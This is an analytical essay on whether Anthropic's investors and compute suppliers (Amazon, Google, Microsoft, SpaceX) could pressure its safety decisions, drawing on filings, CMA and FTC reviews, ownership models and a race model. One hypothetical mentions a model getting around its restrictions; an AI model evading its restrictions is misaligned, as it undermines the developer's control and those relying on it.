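Critics have doubted that the trust is independent of the shareholders. Their main evidence is Anthropic's own description of the trust, which mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary written before the listing, concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably lay in a separate trust agreement, which was not public. That agreement lets groups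 of stockholders go to court to enforce the trust if they have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Amazon and Google have a great deal of equity but no votes, so they may be able to take the trustees to court if non-voting shares count toward that requirement.

Anthropic responds that it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the trust was an experiment that might need correcting, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable case for a failsafe, but it does not answer the complaint that outsiders could not see who could use it.

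The listing partly answered that complaint. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Amazon and Google are not part of that coalition. But the founders and employees own shares, so they stand to lose money from a long pause.

The trust had also gained its majority by then. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's influence in 2026, Anthropic announced Vas Narasimhan's appointment to the board on 14 April and said that directors appointed by the trust were now the majority. Kingston's own answer to whether the trust really elects a majority was "Kinda". Investors previously had their own board seat, which Anthropic created when it set up the trust. Now shareholders as a whole elect every director the trust does not choose, and Founder LLC has 50.1% of that vote.

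According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The warning might alarm a buyer of shares, but it is mildly reassuring about whether Amazon can steer Anthropic's board. It is somewhat credible because a company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. But Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees who are independent of Amazon could still choose directors who would not delay a release.

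### Vetoes, conversion terms and caps

A veto, or "consent right", obliges a company to get an investor's approval before it does something. Start-ups commonly grant vetoes over new share issues, large debts and a sale of the company. Vetoes over financial decisions could also affect safety. A veto over new shares could make it harder to fund a pause, and a veto over the annual budget could limit the computing power that goes to safety research.

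An assessor cannot rule out shareholder vetoes by reading only a company's certificate of incorporation. Since August 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder, in an ordinary contract, that it will not take specified actions without that shareholder's approval. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Google's contracts with Anthropic for computing, distribution and funding, and found no consent rights that would let Google materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy.

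The most important conversion term is the class of shares the lender gets. If a note converts into voting shares, managers may start to treat the lender as a future voter years before it converts. Amazon's and Google's notes convert into Class N shares, so conversion increases their ownership without giving them ordinary votes.

Until a holder converts its notes into shares, it is also a lender, and lenders can sometimes demand early repayment. This would not be much of a threat to Anthropic. Amazon had $6.2 billion of notes outstanding at the time of the October filing, according to NDTV Profit, while Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Amazon would also be foolish to demand repayment, because the shares it could take instead are worth many times more.

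Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of further financing in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a milestone in computing capacity. Like the conditions reported for Amazon's investment in OpenAI, these milestones reward speed. They do not cover capability thresholds or incident disclosure, but they could make a long halt in training more expensive if it delayed the next payment.

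Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*, relaying Bloomberg, describes the cap on Amazon's ownership as a 12% limit on conversions that Amazon has promised to keep. The filing, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, says Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap. If Amazon can waive it, the cap is not a safeguard for Anthropic. Lenders often ask for such limits for their own benefit, for example to stay below a size at which regulators or accounting rules would treat them differently. So whether the cap restrains Amazon depends on whether its promise is binding and for how long.

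The cap matters less for safety than its prominence in the press suggests. Waiving it would increase Amazon's financial interest and bring the company close to a majority of Class N, but would not give Amazon a vote on who runs Anthropic.

### Google's side letter and the CMA's decision

The most detailed public account of an investor's rights in Anthropic is the CMA's November 2024 decision, which found that Google had no material influence over the company. Google also supplied Anthropic with computing power and sold its models through the cloud platform Vertex AI, both on a non-exclusive basis. But some of Google's rights were in a side letter.

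Google and Anthropic signed the first version of that letter in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in it on 18 April 2024, and only because it was investigating Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Companies in the UK do not generally have to notify the CMA of a deal, so the delay does not mean that anyone broke the rules. But a regulator that had relied on public documents would have missed these rights. The rights were also still changing, and the latest version of the letter dates from August 2024, two months after the CMA sent Google its first questions about the partnership.

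The published decision lists three rights from the letter, but two are completely blacked out. The other is a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, with the examples blacked out. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a model release counts as a "significant business issue", or whether Anthropic has to tell Google about a release in advance.

Google had no votes and no right to a board seat, so the CMA considered whether Google's consultation rights could give it influence instead. As in the Amazon case, the CMA accepted that such rights could in principle contribute to influence. It thought they were unlikely to be enough here, mainly because other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights and might want different things. It also found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests in practice. Anthropic told the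 CMA that it did not base its commercial strategy on how its decisions would affect its investors' other businesses.

Other investors' rights dilute one investor's influence only where the investors disagree. The argument that they do so is sensible for commercial policy, where Google would like Anthropic to use more of Google's cloud and Amazon would like it to use more of Amazon's. But suppose that Alder and another large investor both have consultation rights at Birch, both sell Birch's models, and both want the next one by 1 March. Birch's managers would then hear the same request twice, and the second investor's rights would add to the pressure. For release dates, an assessor would have to find out what the investors want before counting their similar rights as a protection.

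The CMA also asked whether Anthropic might follow Google's advice simply because Google knows so much about AI. It said that Amazon and other investors also had considerable expertise. It found no indication in the companies' internal documents that Anthropic gave Google's views particular weight in strategic decisions, or that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy.

These documents are the best evidence in the decision because they show how the companies behaved as well as what they signed. The CMA reviewed a significant volume of them and found a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, which it described as predominantly technical and concerned with carrying out the computing and distribution agreements. That is reassuring in a competition case but less so for safety, since engineers who discuss how to run a model in Google's data centres may well be discussing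 how to secure its weights. The CMA was not looking for discussions of that kind.

The CMA found that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on a single supplier. Amazon was its primary cloud provider in 2023, it sold its models through Google's and Amazon's platforms and its own service, and it was still raising money from a range of investors. The CMA said that a non-exclusive supplier could still have material influence, but it found no indication in the internal documents that Google had gained such influence by supplying computing power or money.

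This part of the decision is probably the most out of date. It used computing figures from 2023, and Google has since signed far larger contracts with Anthropic and bought another $10 billion of its shares. Even in 2024 it offered limited reassurance, because Anthropic avoided depending on Google partly by relying heavily on Amazon, and the CMA had not decided whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.

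## Measuring dependence on an investor for computing power, sales and money

Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls them "strategic business partners", and they supply Anthropic with computing power, sales and money. If Anthropic could not quickly replace what one of them supplies, it would have a reason to avoid upsetting that company.

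Suppose Alder has no votes in Birch but rents Birch most of the computers it uses. If Birch postponed a launch by six weeks, Alder could deliver Birch's next batch of chips in June instead of March and blame a shortage, though it would be unlikely to switch off the computers Birch already rents. Birch's managers might shorten the postponement to avoid the late delivery. Alder's leverage depends on how much Birch would lose, how long Birch would need to recover, and how much Alder would lose.

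### Six measures

Dependence means reliance on a holder for computing power, sales or money that would be costly to replace. An assessor can measure it in six ways:

- Share of computing power by supplier. The best unit is chips or megawatts. Often only spending is public, and it exaggerates the share of an expensive supplier.
- Contract length, and who can end the contract. A long contract that binds both sides stops Birch from leaving, but it also stops Alder from cutting Birch off.
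- Exclusivity. Even without an exclusive contract, Birch may have built its newest model around chips that only Alder sells.
- Share of sales through the holder's platform. This overstates the possible loss, because some customers would follow the model elsewhere.
- Funding tied to milestones. Only money that Birch has not yet received gives Alder leverage.
- Time and cost to switch. If Birch rents 60% of its computers from Alder but could replace them in two weeks, it depends on Alder less than if it rented 20% and needed a year.

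### Anthropic's contracts

These are Anthropic's commitments to the four rival developers that supply its computing power, from the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026.

| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 13.7%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
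| Microsoft | Below 5% | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| SpaceX | None on public record | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Together they make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to computing and infrastructure. The total passed $900 billion before the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so some of the individual amounts may have risen too.

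If Anthropic spends less than its minimums with Google and Amazon, it must pay them the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It has the same right against Microsoft, and can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. These terms make switching suppliers expensive. If Anthropic moved all its Amazon work elsewhere, it would pay the new supplier and still owe Amazon an average of $11 billion a year.

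The table probably understates Anthropic's reliance on Google. Anthropic's largest commitment is $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which produces Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. Mint reports that Google has also guaranteed $19 billion of rent that Anthropic owes for a data centre in Kentucky. The landlord might not have accepted Anthropic as a tenant without that guarantee.

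Anthropic has no exclusive supplier among the three cloud companies. It describes Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner" but sells Claude through all three.

Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies for sales has grown quickly. Amazon and Google handled 47% of its sales in 2025, about $2.16 billion, according to Business Standard. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that those two and Microsoft handled 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Customers buy Claude through an existing cloud account, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The percentages combine the platforms, so no single investor controls access to half of Anthropic's customers.

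The fees that cloud companies charge on Anthropic's sales may be a sign of their bargaining power. Reuters estimated that they kept about 16% of sales made through them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion, while its sales through the three cloud companies were about $7.8 billion. If nearly all of the $2.7 billion went to those three companies, they kept about a third of those sales, roughly double the 2025 rate. But Anthropic has other sales partners too, so the rate could have risen much less.

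Some of Anthropic's funding depends on its performance. Amazon's remaining $15 billion, as described above, depends on computing capacity milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion to revenue targets. About $20 billion of Google's money was still undrawn in October, and Google's $10 billion share purchase at the listing should have reduced that to about $10 billion. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one.

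Anthropic's accounts give some evidence on the sixth measure, switching. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the third quarter of 2026 customers wanted more than it had booked, and it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its long contracts. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and named the short-term computing as a main reason, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations (Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So Anthropic can find a great deal of computing power within months if it pays enough. Moving existing work is a separate problem, described in the prospectus as "costly" and "time-consuming".

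Anthropic warns in its prospectus that relying on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest" and could reduce its access to computing power. It adds that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. These warnings are good evidence that the suppliers have conflicting interests, but they do not show that any supplier has acted on them.

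### SpaceX supplies Anthropic without owning it

SpaceX makes the rival model Grok through xAI, and Musk has publicly attacked Claude, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) recounts. No public record shows SpaceX owning a stake in Anthropic. SpaceX is not among the seven companies Mint named as buyers in the private share sale, or among the large shareholders disclosed in Anthropic's prospectus.

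By some measures, however, Anthropic depends on SpaceX more than on any of its investors. Anthropic announced its arrangement with SpaceX in May 2026 and has since enlarged it. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic will owe about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expects to happen in December. That is more than the average monthly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, and nearly as much as Anthropic's total monthly bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

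SpaceX's accounts suggest that Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX was already large by then. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Anthropic bought about the same amount of short-term computing, $5.0 billion, in those three months. SpaceX therefore probably supplied nearly all of it and received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing capacity would have been smaller, because short-term computing costs more.

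SpaceX can also leave Anthropic more easily than Anthropic can leave Amazon. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. Musk has said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for a short term. In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to make replacement sound easy, because it was trying to show that it did not depend on Anthropic, and such dependence would have obliged it to publish the contracts. But Anthropic's scramble for capacity supports the claim that other buyers exist.

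SpaceX therefore has leverage without owning shares, and an assessor who looked only at shareholders would miss it. Attributing Amazon's leverage to its shares could be a related mistake, because Anthropic would still need Amazon's data centres if Amazon sold all its shares.

Owning shares might even make a threat less believable. At the listing price, Amazon's existing shares in Anthropic were worth about $160 billion, so a step that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would cost Amazon about $16 billion on those shares alone, a loss SpaceX would not face.

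### What the FTC's staff found

Investors and suppliers are often the same companies because the investment deals bring in the supply contracts. The best official evidence of this is a study that staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in January 2025. In January 2024, the agency had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to provide private information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

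Staff found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. Buying shares could thus make a developer dependent on its investor for years, whereas SpaceX only rented out its machines. The cloud companies also obtained rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. Some contracts limited the developer's dealings with other cloud companies.

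The FTC's study also found that the investors received technical and business information that others could not get, including information about models, development methods and customer usage. One cloud company described this information as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". FTC staff thought that moving between clouds could take a long time, partly because different chips need different software, as the FTC explained when it released the report. They also raised the possibility that a cloud company might limit a partner's computing power, but did not report that any had done so.

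This study is stronger evidence than a prospectus because staff could demand internal documents. But they combined their findings across companies, so readers often cannot tell whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft held a particular "control right". Staff warned that the study was too narrow for a full economic or legal analysis. The private information they collected goes up to September 2024, before Anthropic signed any of the contracts in the table above. They listed access to computing power and talent, switching costs, and sensitive information as areas for further attention. They did not list safety, though the same rights could affect it.

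The five commissioners voted unanimously to let staff publish the report, but they agreed less than the vote suggests. Lina Khan, then the chair, warned in the announcement that such partnerships could create lock-in and reveal sensitive information, and planned a separate statement. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak each wrote a statement that agreed in part and dissented in part, and each joined the other's. An assessor should therefore cite the study as the work of the FTC's staff, not as the commission's settled view.

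### How dependence could reach safety decisions

Dependence on an investor could leave a developer with less computing power for safety research, because a shortage forces it to choose between uses. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "significantly underestimated" its needs in the past, which held back product development and deployment. That shortages also affect safety research is an inference. If Alder delivers computing power late, it does not choose which work Birch drops, and may not know. But Birch's managers would be tempted to protect the work that brings in revenue, so the safety team could lose computing time without Alder having considered it.

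A cloud platform's terms could affect how a developer releases and withdraws models. The documented facts are commercial: the cloud companies bill the customers, can see Anthropic's prices and terms, and could favour their own models. Any effect on safety has to be inferred. Suppose Birch finds a dangerous flaw in a model that thousands of Alder's customers use. If the sales contract requires six months' notice before a withdrawal, Birch may have to choose between breaking the contract and leaving the model on sale. If the privacy terms stop Birch from seeing what customers type, Birch has to rely on Alder to search for misuse. An assessor should ask for the notice and privacy terms, because neither would appear in a list of shareholder rights.

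Fixed bills could create pressure to launch models on time. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments falling due within 12 months, or about $8 billion for every six weeks. Older models would keep earning money during a six-week delay to a new one, so the delay would cost less than $8 billion, but the bills would stay the same. Revenue conditions in Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom add to the pressure. If Anthropic misses them, the interest rate on some of its borrowing rises from 9% to 13%, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On $10 billion of such notes, that is another $400 million a year.

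The bills and conditions are documented, but their effect on launch dates is inferred. Most of the pressure has little to do with the AI developers that own part of Anthropic, because they account for only 31% of its commitments. Anthropic would still have to pay Broadcom if Amazon and Google had never bought a share. The size of the commitments probably affects launch dates more than who owns the company.

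The security of model weights is different, because the holder can affect it without persuading anyone at the investee. To run a model, a data centre has to load the weights onto its chips. The operator controls the building, the people who repair the machines, and often some of the software the model runs on. Encryption can limit what those people can access, but the developer still has to trust the operator to install and maintain much of the protection.

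Suppose Birch has promised to protect its weights better before it trains a more capable model. Birch asks Alder to vet more of its technicians and to restrict access to certain rooms. If Alder takes a year to agree, Birch must wait, move the model or weaken its promise, so the delay alone would give Alder influence over a safety decision.

According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently" reach a threshold its safety policy sets for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Reaching it would trigger further safety rules. If those rules require tighter security, Anthropic will need cooperation from every company that hosts the affected models.

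Investors run data centres for Anthropic. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has a campus called Rainier dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. The FTC study documents that cloud partners received sensitive information about models. A host could use its position to weaken or delay protection of the models, though this is an inference. Here too, the influence would come from hosting rather than from owning shares, so the inference also applies to SpaceX. A good host might equally improve security, since Amazon and Google can probably guard a data centre better than a young company could.

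### Why the leverage may be weaker than it looks

Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on any one supplier. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that sends each job to suitable chips across clouds. Forlini reports that this took "years of significant investment". Anthropic is also arranging its own data centre leases, a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. These measures are a fairly strong answer to the claim that Amazon or Google could stop Anthropic from operating. They protect it less against a threat of late delivery, because spare capacity is scarce everywhere and its other suppliers may have none.

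Cash gives Anthropic better protection. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its listing brought in about $92 billion before fees, from about 1.1 billion shares sold at $83 each, based on the totals from Anthropic (2026). It raised another $26 billion in the private sale (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). The total is roughly $250 billion before fees and later spending, more than three times the commitments due within the year. Amazon's undrawn $15 billion now looks small by comparison. Amazon and Google have therefore lost most of the leverage their money gave them, at least while Anthropic's reserves last.

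But money cannot quickly increase the supply of chips. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that, according to a draft of the prospectus, the supply of AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A rich company can outbid others for short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, but only if someone has chips to sell.

The suppliers also need Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the business customers have promised Amazon's cloud division, according to Sean. Amazon also built a data centre in Indiana solely for Anthropic, using chips of its own design, and would have trouble finding another tenant that could use it as effectively. SpaceX gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic but rents out ordinary Nvidia chips, which many developers want. So the need for Anthropic's business restrains Amazon more than SpaceX.

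Amazon and Anthropic need each other, so Amazon is very unlikely to end the relationship over a safety decision. But Amazon could withhold favours and lose little, for example by placing Anthropic lower in the queue for new chips or promoting its own models more heavily to customers. A six-week testing delay is also a small matter commercially, so a mild threat might be enough to make Anthropic shorten it. The same threat would probably fail to make Anthropic abandon its safety policy, because the company has strong reasons to resist that demand. Microsoft's position as OpenAI's supplier raises the same issue, and those two companies have a longer record of actual disputes.

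Some evidence suggests that dependence does not prevent a costly safety decision. Anthropic's October filing disclosed a month-long pause in AI training, according to a Hindustan Times headline. The company owed its suppliers such large sums at the time that the pause is evidence against the view that they can always keep it working at full speed. The evidence would be stronger if a supplier were known to have objected.

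The leverage will also change as the contracts change. Corey Quinn, chief cloud economist at the software vendor Duckbill, said it was "almost a certainty" that Amazon and Anthropic would renegotiate their ten-year deal long before it ended, Mint reports. Google's contract dates from March 2026, and the two companies had already amended it by October. The first fixed period in the SpaceX contracts ends in January 2027. In each negotiation, a supplier can ask for something besides money, such as earlier access to a model. An assessor should compare the dates of those talks with those of launches, delays and changes to safety policy.

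## Working out which way an investor would push

An investor with leverage over a developer may have no reason to use it, or may want the developer to be more careful. Google would earn more from its stake and its data centres if Anthropic sold more, but its own Gemini models would face a stronger competitor, as the Russian article *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* points out. An assessor therefore has to estimate the size of each interest separately for each safety decision.

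### Financial interest and control

The usual method comes from *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000). It separates an investor's financial interest, meaning its share of a company's profit, from its control, meaning its power over the company's decisions. An ordinary share brings both, while a silent stake brings only a financial interest.

Suppose Alder's own business earns A, Birch earns B, and Alder owns a fraction s of Birch. Alder then wants to maximise

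A + sB

Birch's managers have a different aim. The method assumes that they serve their investors, but weigh each investor's interests in proportion to its control. Say Alder has a fraction c of the control over Birch, and Birch's other investors act together and own nothing in Alder. Birch's managers then maximise

c(A + sB) + (1 − c)(1 − s)B

This is the same as maximising B + wA, where

w = c / [cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)]

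The weight w is how much Birch's managers care about a dollar of Alder's profit compared with a dollar of Birch's. If Alder has no control over Birch, c is zero and so is w. A silent stake therefore changes Alder's incentives but not those of Birch's managers. If Alder had 13.7% of the control as well as 13.7% of the profit, w would be about 0.18.

### An invented example

Birch is considering a safety delay that would cost it $10 million. Some of its customers would buy Alder's model instead, which would bring Alder $4 million. In a second version, Alder also rents computers to Birch and would lose $3 million of profit on them during the delay. These figures are invented. The table gives Alder's total gain or loss from the delay, in millions of dollars.

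| | No stake | 5% stake | 13.7% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder only competes with Birch | +4.00 | +3.50 | +2.63 |
| Alder also supplies Birch's computers | +1.00 | +0.50 | −0.37 |

With a 13.7% stake, Alder bears $1.37 million of Birch's loss. If Alder only competes with Birch, it still gains $2.63 million overall and favours the delay. If it also supplies the computers, it loses $0.37 million overall and opposes the delay, although without the stake it would have gained $1 million.

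The stake reverses Alder's preference only because its other gains and losses almost cancel out. If Alder stood to lose $5 million on computers, it would want Birch to hurry whether or not it owned shares. An assessor should estimate the commercial interests before working out the exact size of the stake. Google's and Amazon's lost computing profit is easy to overestimate, because Anthropic owes them minimum payments. A delay would mainly cost them any spending by Anthropic above those minimums and their fees on sales.

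Alder's wishes would also not be enough to change Birch's decision. With a w of 0.18, Birch's managers would treat Alder's $4 million gain as worth $0.72 million, far less than the $10 million the delay would cost Birch. Alder would need about 77% of the control for them to accept the delay. A little control matters most when the investee's managers are nearly undecided. If the delay would cost Birch only $0.5 million on balance, because it also makes an expensive accident less likely, the $0.72 million would be enough for the managers to accept it.

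Which way an investor would push can depend on the decision. Suppose Birch is deciding whether to disclose that a model got around its restrictions. A competitor with no stake in Birch might welcome the publicity, because worried customers could switch to the competitor's model. An investor would lose money on its shares, and if it also sold Birch's model, it might have to explain the incident to its customers. The same investor could therefore want a longer test before release but less disclosure afterwards.

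### What the calculation leaves out

The example ignores any harm that an accident at Birch would do to Alder. Suppose that skipping the tests adds a 2% chance of an accident that would cost Alder $50 million, because customers would lose trust in every company's AI. Including this expected cost of $1 million turns Alder's $0.37 million loss from the delay into a $0.63 million gain, so Alder favours caution again. Neither the 2% nor the $50 million is easy to estimate for a real model, so the assessor may not be able to tell which way a holder would push.

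Some evidence suggests that investors care about damage that spreads between companies. Jody Grewal of the University of Toronto and two colleagues examined about 5,000 US companies between 1995 and 2018, along with nearly 2,400 institutions that invested in several companies in the same industry. Companies with more of this shared ownership tended to show more corporate social responsibility, which includes worker safety, according to *Large common share ownership positively associated with social responsibility, says research* (2022). Grewal's explanation is that one company's misstep can taint its whole industry. But the finding is a correlation, and an AI accident might instead send customers to a competitor that looked safer. If that competitor held a stake in the developer that had the accident, it would gain customers but lose on its investment.

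Legal liability depends more on what the holder does than on what it owns. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, even if the company harms a great many people. A holder that also hosts or sells the model has more reason to fear being sued itself. For a catastrophe, both A and B leave out most of the harm, since it would fall on people who own neither company. So a holder can have a commercial reason to want more testing and still want much less than the public would.

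The formula for w also treats an investor without votes as having no control, which is wrong if Birch depends on Alder for money or chips. An assessor can represent this dependence by giving Alder some control in the formula. There is no reliable way to convert a computing contract into a value of c, so it is better to try several values and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Evidence from other industries

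Economists have mostly studied common ownership, in which the same outside investors own shares in competing companies. AI developers that own parts of one another are an example of cross-ownership. *Common-Ownership Versus Cross-Ownership* (Huse, Ribeiro and Verboven, 2024) examines cross-ownership among carmakers. The evidence on common ownership is much richer, but economists disagree about it.

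The best-known study is about US airlines, whose shareholders include many of the same large funds. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, treated each route as a separate market and compared changes in its fares with changes in common ownership. To measure common ownership on a route, they multiplied the market shares of each pair of airlines together and by a weight like w, then added up the results. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

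Investors might simply buy into airlines whose fares they expect to rise. To deal with this, Azar and his co-authors used BlackRock's purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, in 2009. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so fares are unlikely to have motivated the purchase. The researchers compared routes by how much combining the portfolios would raise common ownership. The results suggested that common ownership as a whole made fares 10% to 12% higher. The purchase itself raised them by about half a percent.

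Azar and colleagues do not think the funds had to tell airlines to charge more. If the main owners never demand tougher competition, managers can settle for what the study calls a "quiet life". The managers at Birch who cancel a delay because they guess that Alder would dislike it also act without instructions. Their guess makes Birch release sooner, however, whereas the funds' silence made the airlines compete less.

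Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) argued in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* that the link between common ownership and fares was probably spurious. Because the measure of common ownership combines ownership with market shares, they tested each part separately. The link remained when they replaced the real ownership data with made-up data, but disappeared when they kept the real ownership data and replaced the market shares. The link also weakened when they assumed that shareholders lose control of a bankrupt airline. That assumption affects a lot of the data, because at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters from 2001 to 2014.

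*A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022), the original team's reply, points out that airlines enter and leave routes, which breaks the test with substitute market shares. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves. The test sets the departed airline's share to zero and keeps the other's at 50%, so measured common ownership falls to zero even though no investor has bought or sold anything. In a comparison limited to airlines present in both of two consecutive quarters, more common ownership again went with higher fares.

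This reply is convincing about the faulty test because the error is arithmetic. It doesn't settle how to measure control, which is the harder problem for AI. Dennis and colleagues found no statistically significant link with fares when they assumed that investors gain control by threatening to sell their shares or talking to managers, rather than by voting. Those are the methods open to an investor without votes.

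Later research covers more industries. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) reviews studies of airlines, banking, pharmaceuticals and venture capital that found higher prices or fewer new competitors, though Tecu also co-wrote the airline study. The drug research is the most relevant to release dates. When a patent expires, other manufacturers may launch cheap copies, which can reduce the original maker's revenue by up to 90%. *Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (Smith, 2026) reports that Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol found significantly fewer such launches where the original maker and the copy makers shared owners. So common owners may affect whether a company launches a product, as well as its price.

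One study examines safety directly, though only workplace safety. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that independent directors improved safety mainly at companies where long-term, employee-friendly investors owned an above-median share. The improvement was smaller where competition was stronger. Owners' preferences can evidently affect safety spending, but here they did so alongside a change in the board, which an investor with a silent stake could not bring about.

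These findings apply only partly to AI. The airline funds had votes, so managers could take their interests into account in the way the formula describes. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, so c is formally zero. The funds also had no airline of their own. A fund with 7% of each of two airlines gains equally from a dollar of profit at either, whereas Google keeps all of Gemini's profit and receives 13.7% of Anthropic's, so its interests are much closer to those of an ordinary competitor. Finally, higher fares are bad for passengers, but softer competition between AI developers might make their models safer.

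### Could shared ownership slow an AI race?

A developer that fears losing to a competitor has a reason to spend less on safety, and the competitor then has a reason to do the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that both could keep cutting safety spending until winning was barely worth it. If each owned part of the other, losing would cost them less.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends. Each developer has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. "Enmity", or e, measures how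 much a developer minds someone else winning safely. At e = 1 it gets nothing from that win, and at e = 0 it does not care who wins.

Suppose Birch's capability is 0.5 higher than Alder's, and both know it. Alder can catch up by choosing a safety level 0.5 below Birch's. If e is 1, this is worth doing whenever Birch's safety level is above 0.5, so Birch chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, Birch can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for Alder to catch up.

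The model does not include shareholdings, but a stake has the same effect as lower enmity. If Alder owns 13.7% of Birch, it receives 0.137 of the prize when Birch wins safely, and its enmity, e, falls from 1 to 0.863. Birch can then raise its safety level to 0.58, which reduces the chance of disaster to 42%. This happens because the stake leaves Alder with less to gain from overtaking Birch, and it does not require Alder to have any influence over Birch.

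The benefit disappears if Alder is ahead. Birch owns nothing in Alder, so it would still cut safety to catch up, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. A one-way stake therefore helps only when its owner is behind. That could still be valuable, judging by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. But the players had no stakes in each other, so the experiment does not test whether a stake would have led the player who was behind to choose more safely.

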